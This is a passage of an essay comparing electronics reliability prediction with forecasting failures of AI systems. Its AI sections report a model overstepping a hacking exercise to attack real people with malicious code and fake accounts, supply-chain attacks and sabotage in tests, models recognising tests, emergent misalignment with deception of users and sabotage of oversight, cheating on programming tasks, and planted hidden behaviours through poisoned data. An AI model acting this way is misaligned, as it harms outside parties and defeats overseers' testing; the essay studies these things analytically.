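For spares, though, a correction of 2.5 would be too large, because Economou left out returned units with no defect, customers' mistakes and unusual bad batches. A technician who removes a healthy unit by mistake still needs a spare to replace it.

Economou points out that for a product with a ten-year life, a constant failure rate can be too high in the first five years and far too low in the last five. The owner may then buy too many spares early, and they may have passed their shelf life by the time the product starts to wear out.

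### Safety analysis and failure reports

A safety analysis also depends on absolute rates. If each of two independent backup units is five times as likely to fail as predicted, the chance of losing both is 25 times the predicted value. A pessimistic prediction is less dangerous, though it may lead the designer to add an unnecessary third unit.

The same problem arises when engineers use a prediction to judge field reports, because a handbook rate that is too high can hide a bad batch. Suppose the handbook predicted five connector failures and five occurred, so the count looks normal. If the handbook rate is ten times too high, healthy connectors would be expected to have only 0.5 failures, and the chance of five or more would be about 1 in 6,000.

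### Lower temperatures and larger swings

The Department also suggests using predictions to decide whether equipment needs temperature control. Critics reply that this encourages designers to lower the steady temperature even though changes in temperature may do more damage. Cushing and colleagues say that reliability is often more sensitive to temperature cycling if the parts have enough margin against extreme temperatures. Electronics Cooling quotes Boeing's view that the supposed relationship between chip temperature and reliability "lacks solid foundational data".

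The Comanche helicopter, whose designers at one time needed cooling to −40 °C, shows how the two aims can conflict. Suppose the equipment sits at 25 °C when off, and its designer lowers the temperature of the card mounts in operation from 0 °C to −40 °C. This brings a transistor on the card down from 105 °C to 65 °C. With the activation energy of about 0.18 electronvolts implied by the handbook's transistor model, the predicted failure rate falls by almost half. But the swing at the mounts each time the equipment starts grows from 25 °C to 65 °C. With an exponent of 1.9, the classic value for tin-lead solder, joints near the mounts would survive only about a sixth as many cycles:

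(25/65)^1.9 = 0.16

The conflict arises because the coolant is colder than the surroundings. Most equipment runs warmer than the room, so a better fan reduces both its steady temperature and its temperature swings, and the handbook's advice is usually harmless. A designer who also used the handbook's 1995 solder-joint model could predict some of the damage from larger swings, but not the standing water that the cold caused in the Comanche.

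### Combining the two methods

Several engineers have proposed using handbooks and physical models together. When the Department began planning revision G of MIL-HDBK-217, McLeish wanted to add physics-of-failure methods to it. Kosinski and colleagues instead choose the best available source for each part, and use a handbook only when there are no suitable records or tests.

Choosing a source separately for each part can make the parts harder to compare. On the imaginary satellite card, two chips had no failures in their makers' life tests, so their failure rates are upper limits. One had a rate of 5.5 FIT at 46 °C and the other 0.07 FIT, before adjustment for use in space. The first rate is 80 times higher only because the second chip had accumulated 80 times as many equivalent test hours. Ranking the chips by these rates would therefore rank them by the amount of testing.

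It is clearer to use the handbook for failures that occur at a roughly constant rate and physical models for the few parts likely to wear out. Suppose an owner runs 100 units continuously for ten years. The handbook gives a rate of 2 failures per million hours for each unit. A fatigue model gives one solder joint a Weibull life distribution with a shape of 4 and a characteristic life of 15 years.

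| Period | Failures from the handbook rate | Failures from the solder joint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 5 | 8.8 | 1.2 | 10 |
| Years 6 to 10 | 8.8 | 16.7 | 25.5 |

The handbook alone would lead the owner to buy the same number of spares for each period, but the combined estimate is a reason to buy most of them later or ask the designer for a better joint. The combined estimate will still be wrong if either of its two inputs is wrong, and the engineer has to make sure that the handbook rate doesn't already include the solder failures. Records from the first five years would test the 8.8 well but the 16.7 poorly, because only about one joint should have failed by then.

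## Predicting the failures of learned systems from observed failure rates

A learned system has no parts list, so an engineer can't look up its components and add their failure rates. The engineer can still start as the handbook's analysts did, by counting failures in past use and assuming that future use will be similar.

A count of observed failures predicts future failures only if people agree on what a failure is and know the operational profile. The trials must also be comparable with each other and with later use, and the system must stay the same.

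Unless someone retrains it, a neural network doesn't change with age as a capacitor does, because its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training sets, and these don't wear out. Many language models choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer and then a wrong one, but the chance of each stays fixed. As with ordinary software, the failure rate still depends on the inputs and surroundings, so it rises if users start asking harder questions.

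### How many trials a low rate takes

The limit for chip tests without failures also applies here, with trials in place of hours. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of failure is below one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure. The trials have to be independent samples from the operational profile. Asking 3,000 questions 1,000 times each would not meet this requirement, because it would cover only those 3,000 questions.

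Running the trials is much easier than for chips, because a tester can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Checking the answers is harder. At one minute each, 3 million answers would take one person 50,000 hours to check, or about 25 years of work. Another model can check them faster, but if it wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, the tester gets about 3,000 false alarms. At a true failure rate of one in a million, there would be only about three real failures to find.

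Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the testing time for life-critical software. If the allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, the mean time to failure is 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

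Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. Their fitted line implies that each fix cuts the probability by a factor of about four. At ten inputs per second, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because each successive bug causes failures less often.

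Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. They set this case aside because flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second. The case is more relevant to a learned system that makes a few important decisions a year, provided the tester knows what those decisions will look like and what the right answers are.

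Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. Suppose someone begins with no knowledge of the failure rate, and the system then runs for t hours without failing. The chance that it survives another s hours is

t / (t + s)

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they wrote their original paper in response to requirements of less than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for some safety-critical systems. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of surviving another 1,000. For its chance of failure in the next hour to be one in a billion, it must have run for a billion hours without failure. Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence from good development practice and from models of a system's structure.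 They concluded that this evidence helps, but not enough to show that a system meets such a requirement.

These results limit what anyone can demonstrate by testing. They don't show that the software is unreliable, and they matter much less for moderate failure rates, which the operator of a large fleet can measure directly.

### Driverless cars

The failures of driverless cars are among the best recorded of any learned system, because a crash is fairly easy to define, companies count the miles, and human drivers on the same roads provide a comparison. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The counts in the table are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes. The confidence limits are calculated with the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses.

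| Crashes involving | Waymo crashes | Per million miles | 95% confidence limits | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.03 | 0.21 |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 1.61 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 3.77 |

Even the upper limit for serious crashes is less than a sixth of the human rate. But there is much less data for individual cities. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles, and Waymo reports this as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about two, so a fleet with the same crash rate as human drivers would still have had a 15% chance of having none.

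Deaths are rarer still. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 250 to 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it does better. Waymo's fleet has only just driven that far, and its figures combine deaths with serious injuries.

The human rates are also uncertain. Waymo cites an official estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and it raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for this. It does not correct the rates for airbag deployments and serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo also adjusts the human rates for where in a city its cars drive, but not for the time of day.

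Insurance records provide a partial check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Waymo took part in the study, so it is not fully independent.

#### Did the early record predict the later one?

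*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an analysis of Waymo's first 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had. After 271.3 million miles, the reduction is 82%. An extrapolation from the early record would have been almost exactly right, despite new software, new cities and a change in how Waymo adjusts the human rates. Waymo tests each software release before using it on the road, which probably helped keep the crash rate from rising.

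Rates in one city have also been a fair guide to rates in another. Waymo's injury crashes range from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, a factor of 1.7, which is smaller than the errors in most handbook predictions. But all of these cities are large and get little snow, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped. The record therefore provides little basis for predicting crashes on an icy country road.

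Companies also have to decide whether to start driving before they have any such record. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes a proposal by Bishop and colleagues, who think companies will inevitably build confidence by expanding in stages. Each stage relies on a claim that may be wrong, so Bishop and colleagues calculate how much driving to allow before the next review. This limits the harm from a mistaken prediction, but staged expansion isn't possible for a product that reaches millions of users on its first day.

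Crash counts mean little without the number of miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares reported incidents involving driverless cars with miles driven in California. The number of incidents rose slightly over time, while the rate per mile fell. Neither trend was statistically significant, and the incidents came from several places, while the mileage data covered only California. The comparison still shows how a growing fleet can have more incidents while becoming safer.

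### Half-lives for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and measured each task's length by how long it takes a person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human time. If it succeeds at half the tasks of length T, its chance of success at a task of length t is

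2^(−t/T)

This is the exponential law with task length in place of age, and T is the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord suggests that a long task is a series of subtasks that must all succeed, much like equipment that stops when any part fails.

METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a half-life of 59 minutes. At a constant failure rate, the model would have an 80% chance of success at 19 minutes, while METR estimated 15 minutes. Ord judged the two figures close enough given the noise in the data. Comparing the curves by eye, Ord found that the exponential fitted about as well overall as METR's two-parameter curve, and called for a formal comparison.

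Human results fit the constant-rate model much less well. People succeeded at about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. Ord gives the model's prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be 0.4%, which is much further from the human result.

#### Later tests of the model

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reviews what followed. Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to the data in 2026 and found shape parameters of about 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models, so the failure rate appeared to fall as the task went on. Ord then withdrew the hypothesis, writing that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life".

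The choice of curve matters most at the high success rates that users want. The table gives the longest task an agent could do at each success rate if its 50% length is 10 hours.

| Chance of success | Constant rate | Weibull, shape 0.9 | Weibull, shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 1 hour 14 minutes | 26 minutes |
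| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 5.4 minutes | 31 seconds |

An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a working day might be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a few minutes, or half a minute. To check the 99% figure directly, a tester would need about 300 runs without a failure on tasks of that length. METR uses the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time as its main measure because it is the easiest to estimate.

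A falling rate across tasks also doesn't show that the rate falls within any one of them. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate of 0.01 per hour on half its tasks and 0.5 per hour on the other half. It succeeds at 46% of ten-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant rate, it would succeed at 21% of 20-hour tasks, but it actually succeeds at 41%, because nearly all the successes at that length are on tasks with the lower rate. Zhao simulated tasks with constant rates that differed from task to task and got a Weibull shape of 0.53, which is between Hamilton's values for people and for models.

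Running each task several times can separate these explanations. In METR's data, every run had the same result for 83% of model-task pairs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Tasks of the same length therefore seem to differ greatly in difficulty. An anonymous 2026 paper that Zhao cites allowed for these differences and found shapes above 1, which would mean the failure rate rises during a task.

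Even this correction assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a task that lasts only an hour. Zhao tested a version of this assumption on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using chains of simple arithmetic. With 100 problems run eight times each, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step problem. A second model showed a larger drop. Most of the drop in Qwen3-8B seems to have come from the longer lists of numbers in the question.

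The failure rate of a step can therefore depend on the task that contains it, just as a capacitor's depends on its circuit. Zhao's arithmetic problems differ greatly from METR's software tasks, so the effect may differ in size. But an engineer shouldn't estimate an agent's reliability on a long task by testing its steps separately and multiplying their success rates.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to test for

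A language model might pass a test of 1,000 questions and still give someone instructions for a chemical weapon after a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast such failures from small samples. Their method doesn't need any failures, because it measures how close each question comes to causing one:

1. Collect questions like those the model will receive in use.
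2. For each question, estimate the probability that the model gives the harmful answer, even if that probability is tiny. For a specific answer, the tester can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.
3. Take the ten questions with the highest probabilities and fit a straight line on a suitable scale.
4. Extend the line to find the worst question to expect among many more.

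On this scale, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant proportion each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose the worst question in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is about 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, for the worst in 10,000 and 10^(−1.8), or 1.7%, for the worst in 100,000.

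Jones and colleagues tested this on questions, written by another model, that sought instructions for dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider set of tests of the worst question, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions.

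The method resembles accelerated testing, but Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the few questions that come closest to causing a failure rather than from tests under harsher conditions. Both methods depend on a fitted law holding beyond the data. Jones and colleagues could check their extrapolation against the larger sample, whereas a chipmaker can rarely make such a check without waiting years.

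Both methods can also miss a failure mechanism that the test didn't trigger. If one question in a million uses a trick unlike anything in the sample, the ten worst questions out of 900 contain no information about it. Jones and colleagues assume that the test questions come from the same distribution as the questions in use, and their simulated attackers don't learn from failed attempts, although real attackers do. The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, but a popular model can receive billions of questions a day.

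### The same failure in different conditions

The rate of a serious failure in Anthropic's Claude models depends heavily on the operational profile. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network but left its internet connection on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations.

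Anthropic had already searched its own records for cases in which its models broke into real outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two searches, neither of which included UK AISI's case.

| Records | Incidents found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 43 runs of UK AISI's exercise | 9 | 1 in 5 |
| About 141,000 hacking-test records with possible internet access | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
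| About 481 million records of many kinds | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The highest rate is about 25 million times the lowest. The counts cover different models and slightly different kinds of failure, but most of the gap probably comes from how often the models had an opportunity to fail. An automatic scan flagged only 9.2 million of the 481 million records for closer review, and the rest showed no sign of internet access. The lowest rate would therefore be a serious underestimate for an agent with an open internet connection. The highest would badly overestimate the rate for ordinary users, since UK AISI had switched off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its general-release models.

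Failures are also hard to count after the fact. The first search missed a set of records in which the model had internet access, and one of those records contained the fourth incident.

### New versions

Developers replace models quickly, and a new version can have very different failure rates. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 and one of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people use, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The rate measured on those earlier models would have underestimated the rate for GPT-6 Astra.

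The rates of different failures can also move in opposite directions from one model to the next. UK AISI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview refused to help with safety research much less often than earlier models. But it continued sabotage about twice as often as the earlier Opus 4.6 in a test of that behavior. A single adjustment for newer models would have been wrong for one of the two rates.

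An engineer could treat an old version's failure record as partial evidence about the new one, as SR-332 does when it combines a handbook rate with field data, but it is difficult to decide how much the old record should count. When a company replaces one capacitor in a controller, the engineer knows that the rest is unchanged. Retraining can change all of a model's weights at once, so nobody can list the parts that stayed the same.

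Waymo seems to be an exception, because its crash rate relative to human drivers has hardly changed through years of updates. Its cars do one job, so the company can reject any release that does it worse. Developers of a general-purpose model can't measure the failure rate of each of its thousands of jobs before every release.

### Models that recognize a test

A capacitor behaves the same in a test chamber as in a radio at the same voltage and temperature, but a language model may behave differently in a test than in use because its input can reveal that it is being tested.

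UK AISI's exercise shows how hard this makes it to interpret a test result. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the exercise in simulation. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded that the people it was attacking were simulated, but the reasons it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

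If the model attacked because it believed the targets were simulated, attacks could be more frequent in tests than in ordinary use. But the belief may have been an excuse rather than the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues sensibly advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, since the original incident involved real people and the model attacked anyway.

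Recognizing a test can also make a model look safer than it is. UK AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less in the re-created exercise, but their output also mentioned being tested more often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The lower rate should carry over to ordinary use if training explains it, but may apply only to tests if awareness does.

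More trials do not solve this problem. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 99% of tests. If it completes 3 million trials without a failure, only 30,000 of them provide information about ordinary use, so the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is one in 10,000 uses rather than one in a million. If the model recognizes every test, the trials set no limit. The tester usually can't tell which case applies, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

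## Predicting the failures of learned systems from their internal mechanisms

An engineer who could calculate a model's failures from its weights would not have to rely on tests that the model may distinguish from real use. Anyone with a copy of a neural network can also read each weight exactly and record every intermediate value as the network runs. This data is more complete than what engineers can get from a solder joint, where they cannot measure every grain.

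The table compares what a solder joint and a neural network offer for each step of a physics-of-failure analysis.

| Step | Solder joint | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Loads | Temperature swings, vibration | Inputs, and how often each kind arrives |
| Sites | Joints shown on a drawing | Patterns of activity that researchers have to find |
| Mechanisms | Fatigue, creep | A few candidates, for a few behaviours |
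| Models | Formulas with published constants | No agreed formulas or constants |
| Validation | Field records that take years to collect | Billions of trial runs, if the network is small |

A few numbers, such as the size and frequency of the temperature swings, describe most of the load on a solder joint. The load on a language model is a text, and changing one irrelevant symbol in it can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The weights also don't show which texts people will send. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, notes that only measurement can reveal how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice. A prediction from the weights therefore still needs an operational profile.

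Failure sites are hard to find even though every weight is visible, because behaviour comes from how thousands of components interact. Reading the weights may not always be enough, according to the same post, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing more than running it would. Ordinary training doesn't scramble a network on purpose, but ARC plans to follow networks through training and record structure as it forms, partly to avoid this problem.

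### Features and circuits

Interpretability researchers try to find which parts of a neural network produce its behaviour, and how. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept, such as sarcasm. A circuit is a group of connected components that carries out part of a computation, such as comparing two numbers.

One common tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activity as a sum of a few features from a very long list. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly to work out what it represents. To test whether a feature causes a behaviour, they strengthen or weaken it while the model runs, which they call steering. A failure analyst similarly applies a suspected load to a good part to see if it breaks in the same way as the failed one.

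### An early sign of emergent misalignment

Researchers found in 2025 that training a language model further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it malicious on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for its mechanism in OpenAI's GPT-4o. One of their models, trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly.

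Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity before and after the bad training. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, steered the model with each, and narrowed the list to ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the models that had received the bad training.

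The proposed explanation is that the original training teaches the model to imitate many kinds of character. Further training on bad examples then strengthens the unpleasant characters, because they would plausibly give such answers. Those characters also have other bad habits, so the model starts to misbehave in ways the examples didn't show.

The change in this one feature separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but this evidence is weakened because the researchers had chosen the feature partly by its activity in many of the same models. Their experiment with mixed training data is a fairer test. They trained models on 6,000 examples each and varied the share of bad ones. Across 44 test prompts, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was already substantially more active at 5% bad data, where the models still scored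 0% for misalignment.

The feature also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. This model scored 0% on the same 44 prompts, but in other tests it deceived users and sabotaged oversight more than before. The feature's increased activity was therefore a sign of a problem that the standard test did not detect.

However, Wang and colleagues have no equivalent of an acceleration factor to convert a rise in the feature into a failure rate, such as the number of malicious answers per million. They also knew which misbehaviour to look for. When they ranked features without using the misalignment test, the toxic persona and three sarcastic ones were still among the top 100, but they did not try to identify the harmful features among those 100 without the test.

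#### Later work on the same failure

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering a single feature caused as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers to be misaligned, and steering in the opposite direction brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found stories about villains and domination.

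A feature that researchers find only after a model has gone wrong could be a symptom of the change. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant patterns before any misaligned model exists, which makes the patterns better candidates for a cause and more useful for prediction.

The mechanism is still in dispute. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful training also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. To separate the two accounts, it proposes training a model on harmful data while forcing it to preserve its other characters. If the model still turned malicious, this damage could not be a necessary part of the mechanism. The answer would affect prediction, because an engineer who watched only for a toxic character could miss this broader damage.

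### Predicting which answers will be wrong

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses known mechanisms to predict individual errors. In one of its five tasks, a model judges whether an item costs between two amounts. Earlier research had found that a model compares the price with each limit and then combines the two results. Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign lowers the model's accuracy, even though the arithmetic is the same.

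To predict whether the answer to a new question is right, Huang and colleagues check whether the model is still using this mechanism:

1. Run the model on the new question and record the internal values that carry the key intermediate result.
2. Insert those values into the model while it answers other questions, for which the researchers have already checked its answers.
3. See how reliably the inserted values produce the answer the model gave to the new question.

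If they produce it reliably, the mechanism is probably intact and the answer is probably right. Huang and colleagues scored the method by AUC-ROC, the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Their method improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods, which used the model's own confidence or internal activity chosen without regard to whether it caused the answer. The advantage was clearest when the questions differed from those used to set up the method.

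This is close to what physics of failure is meant to offer, since knowing the cause still helped when conditions changed and correlations became less reliable. But the method works only for tasks whose mechanism is already at least partly known. The model also has to run on each question first, and a ranking of answers doesn't show how many will be wrong.

### Estimating rare outputs from structure

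The Alignment Research Center wants to calculate failure rates that are too low to measure by testing. The simplest example in its *Competing with sampling* (2025) is a disaster that happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so finding the disaster by trial and error would take about 10¹⁸ runs. But about 3 million runs are enough to estimate the three separate chances, which can then be multiplied.

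Engineers make the same calculation for backup units, and there too it can be badly wrong if the failures are not independent. If the other two conditions hold in 1% of the cases where the first one does, the true chance is 10⁻⁸, which is ten billion times higher than the 10⁻¹⁸ calculated by assuming independence. The method therefore depends on knowing enough about the network's structure to tell whether the conditions are independent.

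#### The first experiments

Wu and Hilton (2024) tested the idea in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using language models with one, two and four layers. They fed the models eight kinds of random text and estimated how often a particular unlikely word would be the model's top prediction for the next word. The true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could use the equivalent of 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to produce most of these words even once.

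One approach searches for inputs that produce a given word, then corrects for how unusual those inputs are. The other, closer to ARC's aim, splits the model's internal activity on each input into two parts and treats the parts as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,536 observations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

Both approaches beat random sampling, but searching for inputs worked better than ARC's own approach. Wu and Hilton were still interested in ARC's approach because a search can fail completely. For example, nobody can find an input that makes a good cryptographic hash function produce a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

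They could check their estimates because the models were small enough to run 4.3 billion times for each kind of text. Running a large model that many times would take a great deal of compute, and a failure much rarer than one in a billion would still not appear.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the test in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found a problem with the scoring. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which someone estimating a real failure rate would not have. Without that adjustment, searching for inputs often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest words.

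Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into more common steps. If a model's internal activity has a one in ten chance of reaching each of nine successive levels once it has reached the one before, its chance of reaching the last is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. This method was generally more accurate than recombining parts when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, recombining did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. A safety engineer might prefer overestimates, but they would be a nuisance to someone deciding which of many warnings to investigate.

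#### Calculating from the weights alone

ARC's main later result doesn't run the network at all. The principle is easiest to see with a single artificial neuron that passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose its input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its average output is then exactly

1/√(2π) = 0.399

Averaging 10,000 random trials would typically give an error of about 0.006. From the normal distribution, the chance that the input exceeds 5 is about 1 in 3.5 million, so 10,000 trials would almost certainly include no such case.

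*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extended this to whole networks of a simple type. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes its averages, spreads and correlations, with corrections for departures from a normal distribution. The table gives the results for networks with 256 neurons per layer.

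| Hidden layers | Efficiency of the best versions compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse than sampling at the most detailed setting |

These figures count arithmetic operations. In actual running time, sampling was often faster, because the researchers had not optimized their programs.

The method did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 random trials, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with an error of less than 30%. That many random trials would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

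All of these networks were untrained, with random weights. This makes the calculation easier, because the sum of many unrelated random quantities is close to normally distributed. Training creates specific departures from that distribution, and the network's abilities may depend on them. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step, updating the estimate as the network learns, to be much harder.

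The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported some progress on trained two-layer networks in 2025. But its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, which introduces a 2026 contest with at least $100,000 in prizes, still describes the problem for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". ARC has also published a set of small trained networks for researchers to explain, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. According to 4o4-ai's *AlgZoo*, the largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

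### Causes that do not add

In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke and colleagues trained models on data that an attacker had tampered with to plant a hidden behaviour. The tampered data could have little or no effect alone, yet produce the behaviour once the researchers mixed in clean data. A handbook for learned systems that gave each type of training data its own contribution to the failure rate and added the contributions up would get this case wrong, because it would treat the clean data as contributing nothing.

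Adding more clean data to a fixed amount of tampered data made the effect stronger. When the total was fixed instead, the effect was strongest for intermediate mixtures and nearly absent when the data were all clean or all tampered. Testing clean and tampered data separately would therefore not reveal the failure.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, clean data had the opposite effect. Further training on fewer than 200 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment that insecure code had caused. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they differ in the behaviours examined and the order of training. Together they show that an engineer can't predict the effect of clean data without knowing what else the model learns from, and when.

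Electronic failure mechanisms interact too, as when moisture gets into a cracked capacitor, but engineers can allow for that because they know both mechanisms. Clarke and colleagues suggest that their result occurs because the clean examples provide a contrast that helps the model learn when to show the hidden behaviour. If they are right, even this odd effect may become predictable.

### Whether there is a list of mechanisms to find

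Neural networks have no list of failure mechanisms, but electronics once lacked one too, and on one view the study of networks is at a similarly early stage. ARC's executive director, Paul Christiano, argues in *Returning to ARC* that networks differ from other computations only in their complexity. Mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of a computation, so he expects explanations to exist for networks too.

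Christiano is less confident that anyone will find such explanations in time. No one can currently predict from the internal workings of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 how often it will solve a set of simple mathematics problems, although running it gives the answer at once. ARC is betting that finding an explanation takes little more effort than training the network. Christiano thinks this is less than 50% likely, and he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals.

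The opposing view is that learned behaviour may have no small set of mechanisms. Metal atoms obey the same laws in every chip, but training keeps whatever reduces a network's errors, which can include many unrelated facts and behaviours. For example, a model that has learned which towns have a railway station contains no deeper reason for the list. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, raises the concern in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that some behaviour may reflect regularities like this, with no deeper explanation. Any method of explanation must also divide limited computing power between the things it could explain, a problem Matolcsi considers "extremely hard".

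If the field is only immature, the same mechanisms should recur in new models, and constants measured on one model should work for the next. For example, a given rise in the toxic persona feature would imply roughly the same increase in malicious answers in both models. Researchers should also come to understand trained networks with far more than 32 parameters, and calculations from structure should start to beat sampling on them. If there is no small set of mechanisms, warning features will detect the kinds of failure that people have already studied but miss new ones. Each retrained model will need a new investigation, and explanations will get longer about as fast as the networks get larger.

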